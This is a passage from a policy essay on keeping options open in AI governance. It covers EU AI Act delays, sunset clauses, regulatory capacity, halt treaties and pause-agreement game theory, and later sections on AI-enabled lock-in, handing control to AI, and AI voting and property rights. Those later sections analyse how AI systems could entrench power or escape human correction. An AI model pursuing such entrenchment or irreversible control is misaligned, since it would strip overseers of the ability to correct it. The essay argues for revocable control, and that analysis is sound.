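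The delay meant that companies that had prepared for August 2026 had spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that had gambled on a postponement saved it. More companies may gamble next time, which would leave fewer of them ready and make another postponement more likely. People whose job applications or benefit claims go through these systems also have to wait another 16 months for the protection.

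Some of the loss will continue after the delay ends. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the duties, unless it significantly changes the design. A later date therefore lets more systems qualify for the exemption, which makes it a clear example in AI law of waiting that closes off choices. The original Act requires systems meant for public authorities to comply by August 2030 regardless. AI products change often, which should shrink the exempt group over time, but the exemption also gives companies a reason not to improve old designs.

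Lawmakers also rejected the Commission's proposal for a more flexible start, in which duties would begin a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards and other tools were ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the Council and the Parliament both insisted on fixed dates. For stand-alone systems, the proposal would have started duties six months after that confirmation, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Lawmakers fixed the start at that latest date, giving up the chance of an earlier start in return for certainty. That chance was probably small, since only one standard was out by October 2026.

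### Reviews that come before the evidence

A review clause requires officials to review a law on a schedule, but the law stays in force if they do nothing. *Article 112* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to check the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, and to report more broadly by August 2028 and every four years after that.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is the first of the yearly checks. The Commission consulted member states in spring 2025, about a year before the report came out, and they mostly said that changes would be premature. The bans had applied only since February 2025, nobody could enforce them until August 2026, and the high-risk duties had not begun.

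The Commission also reviewed 3,791 AI incidents reported from January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about 30 per cent deserved a closer look. It found one likely gap in the Act's bans: AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The 2026 amendment has prohibited such systems since 2 December. So the EU can tighten the Act as well as delay it, at least when the harm is obvious and few people defend the product.

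Some parts of the Act are easier to change than others. The Commission can itself add a high-risk use within the eight areas the Act lists, if the use is at least as risky as those already there. To remove one, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not lower overall protection. It therefore can't drop a use merely because the duties cost more than they are worth. Changing the bans or basic definitions takes new legislation. Winter and Bullock note that the Act regulates models rather than the companies that make them, which has left developers unsure when a modified model counts as a new one. They would let agencies update such definitions, though they accept that this gives unelected officials more power.

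Regulatory sandboxes are meant to supply evidence that reviews lack. In a sandbox, a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision, following an agreed plan, before it has to meet the rules in full. The Commission expects sandboxes to reveal gaps in the Act and disputes over its meaning. But each member state now has until August 2027 to open one, a year later than the original deadline and only four months before the first high-risk duties begin.

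Research on earlier sandboxes has looked more at what companies gain than at what regulators learn. Cornelli and colleagues found that financial technology firms in the United Kingdom's sandbox raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering it. That finding is useful if the aim is to help start-ups, but it doesn't show that the regulator wrote better rules. Companies also volunteer for sandboxes, so careless companies, whose products a regulator most needs to see, may stay away.

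### Do expiring laws expire?

A sunset clause goes further than a review because the law lapses on a set date unless legislators renew it. This makes a bad law easier to end, but it can also end a good one. The table uses the earlier model with even odds. It assumes that, for nine years after the evidence arrives, a needed law brings a benefit of 1 a year and an unneeded law brings a loss of 1 a year. The percentages are invented.

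| Choice | Chance that a needed law is in force after the evidence | Chance that a harmful law is in force | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent law now | 100% | 80% | 0.9 |
| Wait, then try to legislate | 40% | 0% | 1.8 |
| Law with a sunset clause and a careful review | 90% | 30% | 2.7 |
| Law with a sunset clause and near-automatic renewal | 95% | 75% | 0.9 |

A temporary law is better than both a permanent law and waiting to legislate if legislators review it carefully before deciding whether to renew it. If they renew it almost automatically, it is no better than a permanent law.

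Some laws with sunset clauses have lapsed, and others have been extended. The US ban on certain assault weapons, passed in 1994, lapsed after ten years. Most of the 2001 tax cuts were due to end in 2010, but Congress extended them for two years and then made most of them permanent. Utah's 2024 AI law was due to expire in May 2025, but the state extended it to July 2027 and narrowed some of its duties. These cases are too few and too selectively chosen to show how often such laws lapse, but they suggest that what happens at the deadline depends on who is organised to defend the law, not only on how well it has worked.

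Useful laws can also lapse because legislators are busy with something else. A 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks expired at the end of September 2025, as the US government shut down. Congress revived it only in November. GovTech reports that the June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan would extend the law to 2035.

### Who bears the uncertainty

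Rinehart concedes that a regulator's option to act later creates regulatory uncertainty for companies. By Bernanke's rule, a company that may face a new law next year also has a reason to wait, and may put off an investment that would be worthwhile with or without the law. Baker, Bloom and Davis found in 2016 that US firms more exposed to government decisions invested and hired less when policy uncertainty rose. Declining to legislate doesn't remove this uncertainty, since companies can still expect a law later.

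An expiry date can have a large effect. Congress let a tax credit for wind farms lapse in 1999, 2001 and 2003, and each time new installations fell by more than 70 per cent the following year. The credit's absence explains only part of each fall, because developers had also rushed to finish projects before the deadline.

Short-lived rules do less damage where compliance doesn't require long-lived equipment. A wind farm takes decades to repay its cost, while testing a model or reporting an incident mostly takes staff time, which a company can redirect if the duty ends. A three-year sunset clause is therefore easier to justify for reporting rules than for rules that determine where companies build data centres or which chips they buy.

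## Paying now for the ability to act later

A legislature that puts off a law on AI can usually still pass it later. But the law will achieve little if no agency has the staff to test a model, the right to inspect a data centre or the means to stop a training run. A government without these does not yet have an option that waiting could preserve. Acquiring them costs money and can take years.

Suppose a new kind of AI has an even chance of being dangerous, everybody will learn in a year whether it is, and stopping it if it is dangerous would avoid a loss of 10. The news is worth 5 on average to a government that can certainly stop it, 2.5 to one with an even chance of stopping it, and nothing to one that can't.

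Starting late also causes long delays. Suppose that the ability to act takes three years to build, and that the need for it arises at a constant hazard rate, after five years on average. A government that starts building only when the need arises will always be three years late. One that starts today has a 55 per cent chance of finishing in time, which reduces its average delay to about nine months.

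### The case for preparing to regulate

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building up their ability to regulate well. They make four assumptions:

- Within ten years, AI may change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to handle them.
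- A technology that matters so much to national security will need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

Under the last assumption, the argument for waiting becomes a reason to spend money now. If governments could build capacity in a few weeks, they could put off building it until they saw a danger.

Winter and Bullock reject leaving AI to the market because transformative AI could matter as much to armies as nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone would leave to the market. A government that has to act suddenly, without information or experts, is also likely to regulate too harshly or to harm companies without protecting anyone. They reject strict early rules because governments predict technology badly. They answer the argument that even a small risk of extinction outweighs any benefit by saying that AI might also prevent a catastrophe,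 such as a pandemic, and that research would continue in authoritarian countries.

Winter and Bullock first recommend collecting information. Companies would publish what is safe to publish and report what is more sensitive to a government agency, and independent auditors would later check both. The burden can be small. A proposed federal reporting rule, which officials later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Winter and Bullock would also protect employees who report a serious danger, even if their company has broken no law. California's protection for reports of catastrophic risk covers only staff whose job is to deal with such risks.

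Information is of little use to an agency that can't interpret it, so they would raise pay, speed up hiring and create a reserve of private experts the government could call on in an emergency. Government testing of new models would produce evidence and train the testers. Agencies would share results with each other and with allies.

They would give agencies flexible legal powers, including rules that take effect only when a stated trigger occurs. They would also have the government set security standards for AI laboratories and make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts. Once a foreign state has stolen a model's weights, a government can no longer keep the model's abilities from that state by delaying release. Their last recommendation, not to preempt state laws before deciding on a federal approach, costs nothing.

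### How much is the ability worth?

Winter and Bullock write that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on optionality. They argue that even if a measure is 95 per cent likely to be a waste of money, a 5 per cent chance of improving the most important transition in history would justify the cost a thousand times over. In *Import AI 456*, Clark quotes a version of the essay that has "extraordinary" in place of "almost unlimited".

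The argument works well for a small programme. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney puts the cost of a US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that could carry out the government's own AI plan at about $84 million a year. With a 5 per cent chance of success, a year's funding breaks even if success is worth $1.68 billion. If a bad transition would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, success only has to make one 0.0017 percentage points less likely. It is much bolder to claim that the funding would repay its cost a thousand times over, because success would then have to reduce the probability by 1.7 points.

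It does not follow that spending should be almost unlimited, because each extra dollar usually achieves less than the one before. Suppose that complete capacity would be worth V, after allowing for the chance that nobody needs it, and that every $1 billion halves the remaining chance that the government can't act. In billions of dollars, spending C is then worth

V(1 − 2^(−C)) − C.

The best amount to spend is about $9.4 billion if V is $1 trillion and about $16.1 billion if V is $100 trillion, which is only 70 per cent more spending for stakes a hundred times as large. Nobody knows how quickly the returns fall, but the size of the stakes isn't enough to determine how much to spend.

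Governments spend so little that this may not matter for some time. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and the European Commission's AI Office employed more than 125 people. Bullock (2026) reports that the UK institute receives ten times the funding of its US counterpart, CAISI, which would give CAISI roughly $9 million a year. Even Watney's $84 million is less than the political fund Leading the Future had at its launch.

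Money may not be the main obstacle. Watney, of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, blames CAISI's small budget on inertia, other priorities and a lack of political interest. Skilled people are also scarce. Bullock mentions that Meta has offered leading AI researchers pay packages of more than a billion dollars, which no agency can match. A government that suddenly multiplied its budget by a hundred would struggle to find enough people to spend it well.

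The 95 per cent argument also compares spending the money with doing nothing, when the proper comparison is with the next best use. If the same $84 million would do more good in safety research or vaccine development, it should go there first, however large the return on CAISI. Political capital is even harder to expand, since legislators can't spend the same time on two bills.

### Acting too readily, or never

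In this argument, failure means wasted money, but people can also misuse the capacity to act or leave it idle. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that strong action against AI will prove necessary. The action is worth 100 if it is necessary and does harm of 50 otherwise, and the capacity to act costs 1. The value of that capacity then depends heavily on how the government uses it.

| What the government does with its capacity | Value |
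|---|---|
| Acts whenever it should, and only then | 19 |
| Acts half the time when it should, and never otherwise | 9 |
| Acts whenever it should, and a quarter of the time when it shouldn't | 9 |
| Acts whenever it should, and half the time when it shouldn't | −1 |
| Never acts | −1 |
| Always acts | −21 |

Overusing the capacity can do far more damage than leaving it idle, which wastes what it cost. Winter and Bullock accept that regulators who have new powers may start to imagine problems that call for them. They rely on elected politicians to supervise agencies, and they argue that powers to gather information and hire experts aren't easily abused. Clark, who works at Anthropic, supports their recommendations but is less confident on this point, because a determined government can stretch a power well beyond what its drafters intended.

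Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list for a similar reason. They cite the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. Courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. But people might want the government to have these powers in a real emergency.

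Supervision is also weaker if the people who supervise an agency are the ones who want to misuse it. A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that the Supreme Court had ruled a week earlier that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which makes it harder to build an expert staff. An agency that only tests models and publishes the results is less dangerous if misused than one that can shut down data centres, because it has little power to coerce anyone.

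Critics who want stricter rules have the opposite worry, that preparing to act will become a reason not to act. Bullock concedes that radical optionality won't go far enough for them but argues that they should still prefer it to the status quo. That is true if the new capacity adds to whatever legislators would have done anyway. But suppose legislators drop an early law that would have been worth 12 because they can point to the new agency. In the second row of the table, building the capacity would then leave society worse off by 3. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Information can also make stricter laws more likely by revealing problems that legislators would otherwise have missed.

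### When a series of decisions is really an option

Management scholars faced a similar problem when companies began to describe their experiments as real options. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that investing in stages does not by itself create an option. Staging is valuable because the company can stop after bad news, so a company that won't stop has only divided a large payment into smaller ones.

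Someone who holds a share option can't change the share's value and can look up its price every day. But a company developing a technology affects what it learns, and no result ever proves that the project has failed, because the engineers can always ask for another year or suggest another market. Executives see one project among many, but its managers have staked their careers on it. One firm had a group of projects that it called "death row". It had formally recognised that they needed to end, but it kept letting them continue.

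Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to set milestones, deadlines and limits for a project before it begins. The drawback is that a company may then abandon a project that failed at its original purpose but led to something else worth pursuing. *Real options and real tradeoffs* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004), a reply to their critics, distinguishes experiments that uncover new possibilities from investments that give access to follow-on steps specified in advance.

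The items on Winter and Bullock's list fall on both sides of this distinction. A power to block the release of a model that fails a named test lets its holder take a specified step, so analysts can at least try to value it as an option. Hiring talented people and hoping they will prove useful is closer to open-ended search. It may be a very good use of money, but its value doesn't come from a choice that anyone can yet describe.

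A government may find it hard to start acting, much as companies find it hard to stop a failing project. Nobody can prove beforehand that the next model will be dangerous, or that a failing project will never succeed, so there will always be a case for one more test. Rules with a trigger address this by setting in advance what evidence is enough, though companies may then try to avoid the trigger. The same rules can state what evidence would close the programme, since its staff are unlikely to say that nobody needs it.

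If no such rules exist, a crisis may determine when governments act. Watney notes that large policy changes often come in bursts, as when the United States created NASA within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik. He recommends drafting laws before a crisis, because legislators will otherwise use whatever proposals are available.

### What a halt would require

The ability to stop the development of more capable AI is the clearest example of an option that governments would have to build. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has been working out how to build it. Its 2025 report, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, distinguishes an "off switch", the ability to halt AI development on demand, from the halt itself. As with Carlsmith's brakes, people can support building the off switch without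 supporting a halt.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a leading model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility.

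The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year. After five years at that rate, 16 chips could do what takes about 3,900 today, so the limit on unmonitored chips would no longer protect anyone. Enforcement would start with trade restrictions and sanctions and could extend to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres.

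To enforce such a treaty, governments would have to find most of the world's AI chips, follow new ones from the factory, and tell whether a data centre is training a model or only running one. They would also have to convince rivals that they were hiding nothing. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to enforce a treaty and judges how hard each would be to reverse. The table gives examples.

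| How hard to reverse | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; training or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | Chips spread too widely to find; training across many small sites; public dependence on AI |
| Reversible | Companies' political influence; states that refuse inspections; weak enforcement |

The most important change would come when a company trained a dangerous model, even if the company never released it. Training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a government could never prove to others that it had deleted every copy. It would then have to monitor even small groups of chips. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could greatly speed up the development of a more dangerous one. Amodei believes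 that AI has already begun to speed up its own development, so governments may have less time than the table suggests.

Many of the preparations would be useful even if no halt took place. The draft treaty's appendices recommend tracking chips, improving security at AI companies, opening hotlines between Washington and Beijing, and testing inspection methods. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that governments could use the same methods to restrict particular dangerous activities. Knowing where the chips are would also help officials catch smugglers.

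Experience with verifying nuclear arms treaties is moderately encouraging. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system for each of three kinds of treaty, although weaker earlier systems had failed badly. Baker concludes that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems of checking very large AI training runs would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Making those preparations is part of what it takes to keep the option of an AI treaty open.

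The option to halt AI development doesn't fit easily with radical optionality. Winter and Bullock want measures that hardly affect innovation, and they consider a treaty against frontier AI both unrealistic and a bad idea. But while companies keep improving their algorithms, the option loses value, however many inspectors governments hire. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason not to put off a pause. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and once somebody has trained a dangerous one, stopping is much harder. Preserving the option for long would therefore mean restricting some research before anyone has proved that a halt is necessary.

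The halt might also be hard to undo. The draft treaty has no expiry date, and amending it requires consensus on a council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block a change. A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. These terms make cheating less attractive, but they would also prolong a halt that turned out to be a mistake.

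Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse monitored data centres and lists of researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This argument should matter to people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who don't would be accepting new surveillance to prevent something they consider unlikely.

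### Why an agreement may weaken with time

A halt may become harder to sustain even if both countries observe it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement between a leading country and one that is six months behind. Both stop improving their AI, but each can secretly start again. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader's AI did not improve. But both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The follower would need 8.6 months to catch up after a one-year pause, and 5.7 months after a two-year pause.

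Inspectors have to discover a secret programme before it catches up. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, racing is worth 1, and an undiscovered secret advance is worth 3.2. If the other country discovers the advance in time, it resumes its own programme and both are back to racing. A country that cheats and has a chance d of being caught can therefore expect

d × 1 + (1 − d) × 3.2,

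which is less than 2.5 when d is above about 32 per cent.

The less time inspectors have, the more intensively they must work to reach that chance. If they have w months, enough monitoring costs each country 10.3/w under Gan's cost assumptions. Neither country will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so inspectors need at least 6.9 months. After 18.9 months of pause, the follower can catch up in less time than that, and the agreement can no longer hold. The next table shows how other assumptions change this date.

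| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The other country needs two months to resume its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Inspectors also verify that both do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

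The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and some of the assumptions are generous. A 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter a government that cares only about its average payoff, but it leaves a 68 per cent chance that a secret advance would succeed. Reducing that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would require each country to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

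The results also change when Gan replaces the chosen risks with those from the AI development model on which the example is based. In that model, a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, so the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating, and its threat to resume isn't credible for the first six months. With monitoring at its original price, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. However, the example treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, whereas in the underlying model a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still reach the final stage of development first.

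A five-year pause like the one in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would run past every date in the table. To make it last, the two countries could slow the growth of computing power, tighten inspections over time, or make monitoring much cheaper. Halving the cost of monitoring adds at least 13 months in Gan's example, more than any other change in the table. The date of month 31.8 is when the planned 36-month pause is too close to its end for cheating to succeed, not when cooperation fails. Governments can pay for research into cheaper monitoring now, before they agree to a pause.

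## Giving AI systems lasting power or legal status

Gan's pause agreements break down within a few years because inspectors can't keep up with faster computers. Advanced AI could also create the opposite problem, an arrangement that keeps itself in place so that later people can't change it even if they want to. Philosophers call this lock-in. It can remove people's ability to correct almost any mistake, whereas logging a forest removes one option.

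### How AI could make an institution permanent

*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values, and to keep institutions working towards them, for millions and perhaps trillions of years. It does not argue that anyone should do this. Past regimes ended because their founders died, their officials changed their minds, their subjects rebelled or their rivals conquered them, and the paper argues that AGI could deal with each of these threats.

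When founders die, they leave only words, which their successors reinterpret. With AGI, they could leave a system that understands what they meant, and later officials could start a fresh copy of it to settle each dispute. Because the system is data, copying can protect it from decay. Suppose that each copy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of damage in any year, independently of the others, and that a machine compares the copies every year and restores the majority version. Most of the copies would be damaged in the same year about three times in a million years if there were three copies, and about once in 29 billion years if there were seven.

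AI systems could replace officials, soldiers and police. They would not age, and supervisors could compare each one with the stored original and replace any that had changed. An institution with such a workforce would no longer depend on people who might rebel. If it also had more economic and military power than all its rivals combined, nobody outside could overthrow it either.

The storage step is the strongest part of the argument. The workforce step requires AI systems that reliably do what their founders intended, which nobody yet knows how to build. If the systems share a hidden fault, extra copies do not help, because they all fail together. The systems would also have to learn in order to handle new situations, and learning might change their goals unless engineers could store the goals separately from everything else. The last step requires one institution, or a firm alliance, to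 dominate the world.

An institution has an even chance of lasting a million years only if its yearly risk of collapse from all causes stays below about 0.7 in a million. No evidence from human history could support a figure that low. But a lock-in of 1,000 years would be bad enough for the people living under it, and an even chance of that requires only a yearly risk below 0.07 per cent.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of a paper by the philosopher William MacAskill, lists other routes to lasting effects, including a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first people who do not die of old age. MacAskill is not very confident that any of them will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough to prepare for.

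### A long reflection before permanent decisions

MacAskill and another philosopher, Toby Ord, have proposed that humanity should first reduce the risk of its own destruction and then enter a "long reflection", postponing permanent decisions while it works out what is worth doing. Settling other star systems is the usual example of a decision to postpone (*Quotes about the long reflection*). The suggested lengths collected in Hanson (2021), *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's perhaps a million years.

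Humanity would lose little of its distant future by waiting. Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe beyond humanity's range each year, so even a million-year wait would lose only 0.02 per cent. People alive now would also lose little if humanity postponed only the settlement of other stars. If it postponed superintelligence too, they might die before superintelligence could help to cure them, a loss that Bostrom's timing model includes.

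Hanson, an economist, thinks the reflection is a spectacularly bad idea, partly because it would be hard to enforce. Much irreversible change comes from millions of small choices about where to live, what to build and how to raise children, and nobody chooses the combined result. Preventing such change for centuries would take a government with power over the whole world. That government could not allow exceptions, because a single group that settled space early could end the reflection for everybody.

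Such a government might never give up its power. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that people who never intend to end the reflection gain control of it. Over a century the chance is about 10 per cent, and over 1,000 years it is 63 per cent. To keep the chance at 10 per cent over 10,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 100,000. The most obvious way to achieve that is to have AI systems enforce the rules, which is the method of lock-in that Finnveden and colleagues describe. MacAskill acknowledges a version of this problem in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He calls it the lock-in paradox, meaning that people may have to make some institutions permanent to prevent a worse kind of lock-in.

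*the long reflection as the great stagnation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that limits on physical progress could make people worse at reasoning and slow their moral progress. That would defeat the reflection's purpose, which is to produce wiser decisions. The objection resembles Gans's point about AI that some things become clear only through use. People may learn little about a way of life from discussion if they have never lived it.

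Other critics question whether anyone has the right to plan this. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, accuses MacAskill's movement of claiming to legislate for humanity without its consent. It also notes that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting values were spread by conquest. The complaint applies most strongly to a reflection that a few people design and impose, and less to measures that keep power dispersed, such as elections and free speech, which many people already support.

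The forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* suggests that it may not make sense to treat safety and reflection as separate stages. Setting up a world police force to prevent catastrophe, for example, would already settle much of what the reflection was supposed to leave open.

### Will later people choose well?

Keeping an option open helps only if the people who later hold it use it well. The "max" in Traeger's formula for learning implicitly assumes that whoever decides in the second period always makes the better choice.

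In Traeger's example, the project gains 3 after good news and loses 1 after bad news. Suppose that later decision-makers respond correctly with probability c and otherwise do the opposite. Waiting is then worth

β(2c − 0.5),

compared with 1 for acting now. At β = 0.9, waiting is better only if c is above about 81 per cent. An unreliable test had to be right equally often in the earlier version of the example. But a person can ignore a bad test, while nobody alive today can overrule bad decision-makers in the future.

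The objection lowers the value of waiting, and it also implies that preserving options gives the least protection in the cases where people would most want it. If later generations are wise and kind, they will probably make a good future in many circumstances. If they are cruel, or a dictator decides for them, the people who hold the options will misuse them.

The main reply is that people are uncertain about values, so those who would decide permanently today may also choose badly. Suppose that humanity must pick one of two lasting arrangements, and that people now have a 60 per cent chance of picking the better one, while their descendants, after more thought, would have an 80 per cent chance. If a correct choice is worth 1 today and 0.9 after the delay, and a wrong choice is worth 0, then waiting is worth 0.72 and choosing now is worth 0.60. If a tyrant might take over in the meantime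 and would pick correctly only 20 per cent of the time, waiting remains better as long as the chance of a takeover is below about 22 per cent.

Nobody can check moral answers the way they could check what is in a forest, and these numbers do not account for that difficulty. Most people now think earlier generations were wrong to accept slavery, but some later changes in values may be drift, and the people whose values have drifted will see the change as progress. Still, someone unsure of their own values has a reason to prefer institutions that can correct errors to a fixed answer. They also have a reason to improve the odds that later decision-makers will choose well, which is a better use of effort than postponement alone.

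### The dispute over handing control to AI

In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander published *Against Against Handover*, which distinguishes successionism from handoverism. Successionism is the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at humans' expense. Handoverism is the view that humans should pursue their own interests, but that putting AI systems that share those interests in charge may be the best way to do so. According to Parekh, Alexander finds handoverism plausible and notes that almost everybody in AI safety rejects successionism.

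*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes people at AI companies who welcome a handover and others who are resigned to it because they think the likely alternative is extinction. Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies supports a handover, and that support is higher among core staff inside them. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and was reporting an impression, so this is weak evidence for the exact figures.

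The best argument for handing control to AI is that doing so could save lives. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that supporters believe refusing to let AI decide becomes irrational or even unethical once it demonstrably cures diseases and prevents disasters better than people do. They draw a comparison with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if the cars are safer.

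A second argument is that nobody has a stable alternative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dislikes handover but finds that every alternative except not building superintelligence is either worse or would soon fall apart. Mowshowitz quotes someone at OpenAI, writing as roon, who observes that organisations with different goals all end up giving more of themselves to AI because those that do so succeed.

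Opponents of handing control to AI begin with the question of consent. Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would have agreed to one. Anthropic's Dario Amodei compares the question to older arguments about autocracy. He wrote on 25 November that even if one ruler could decide faster and better, society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). On this view, people lose something when they stop governing themselves, even if the AI governs well. OpenAI's Sam Altman has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, also opposes one.

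The comparison with cars supports a weaker conclusion than the people who use it want. Each car journey is a separate test, so a safety record builds up over millions of trips, and an owner who loses confidence can stop using the car. Nobody could build up such a record for an AI ruling the world. Alexander's boldest version would apply only once people had determined "to our own satisfaction" that a godlike AI was fully aligned, meaning that it shared their interests. But they would have to predict how it would behave once they could no longer overrule it, using only its behaviour while they still could.

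Giving an AI control that people can revoke would bring most of the benefits of giving it permanent control. Suppose an AI has a 95 per cent chance of being trustworthy. Permanent control is worth 100 if the AI is trustworthy and −1,000 if it isn't, for an average of 45. Revocable control is worth only 90 if the AI is trustworthy, because people sometimes overrule it wrongly, but they can stop an untrustworthy AI after a loss of 50, so the average is 83. With these values, permanent control is better only if people are at least about 99 per cent sure that the AI is trustworthy.

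That result depends on people being able to take control back. With these numbers, revocable control would still be better if they could stop a bad AI more than one time in five, even if they lost the full 1,000 whenever they failed. Mowshowitz's point about instability is therefore more serious, because if competition pushes everyone to give up the means of taking control back, the revocable arrangement becomes permanent.

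### Who supports a handover, and what counts as one

On 25 November, weeks after the dispute became public, Mills reported that a common view inside Anthropic favours surrendering some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei had said in February 2026 that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though he has also said that humans should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

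Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover, based on his writing and on more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz, by contrast, finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public.

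Amodei's distinction is useful but hard to maintain, because governing consists largely of tasks. Suppose a government gives AI 20 functions, from tax audits to air defence, and has a 95 per cent chance of being able to take back each one. If those chances are independent, it has only a 36 per cent chance of being able to take back all 20. Staff who stop doing a job lose the skill, as the Polish doctors may have done. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by Castro, fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People might then keep a legal right to overrule AI without knowing when to use it.

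Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that AI will take over the direction of society. He told an audience at Harvard that people in the industry hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). Ball later adapted the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). If he is right, the belief is dangerous in itself, because people who think a choice is already lost won't give anything up to keep it open.

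In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) notices the same resignation in everyday life, for example in a speaker who had obviously let Claude write every slide. Such habits are easy to change one at a time. For the companies, Mowshowitz describes a modest first step proposed by Apollo Research, which is that governments should require each company to report how far it has automated its own AI development. These reports would at least show how much control people have already given away.

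### Rights, votes and property

AI systems could also gain lasting power through the law. A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. Companies are already legal persons, so a legal person does not have to be human or have feelings. But companies act through people, and an AI system might not. Anyone with enough computing power can also copy an AI system thousands of times in a day.

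Votes would be the hardest right to withdraw. Suppose a country with 150 million human voters gives the vote to a million AI systems, their number doubles every year, and taking the vote away needs a two-thirds majority. After a little over six years there would be 75 million of them, a third of the electorate, and they could block repeal.

Granting AI systems property rights would take longer to become irreversible. If they began with 1 per cent of a country's wealth and their holdings grew by 20 per cent a year while everyone else's grew by 3 per cent, they would own half after about 30 years. Long before then, people would have lent them money, worked for them and signed contracts with them, and would lose out if the AI systems' rights were cancelled. Many constitutions also restrict the seizure of property without compensation.

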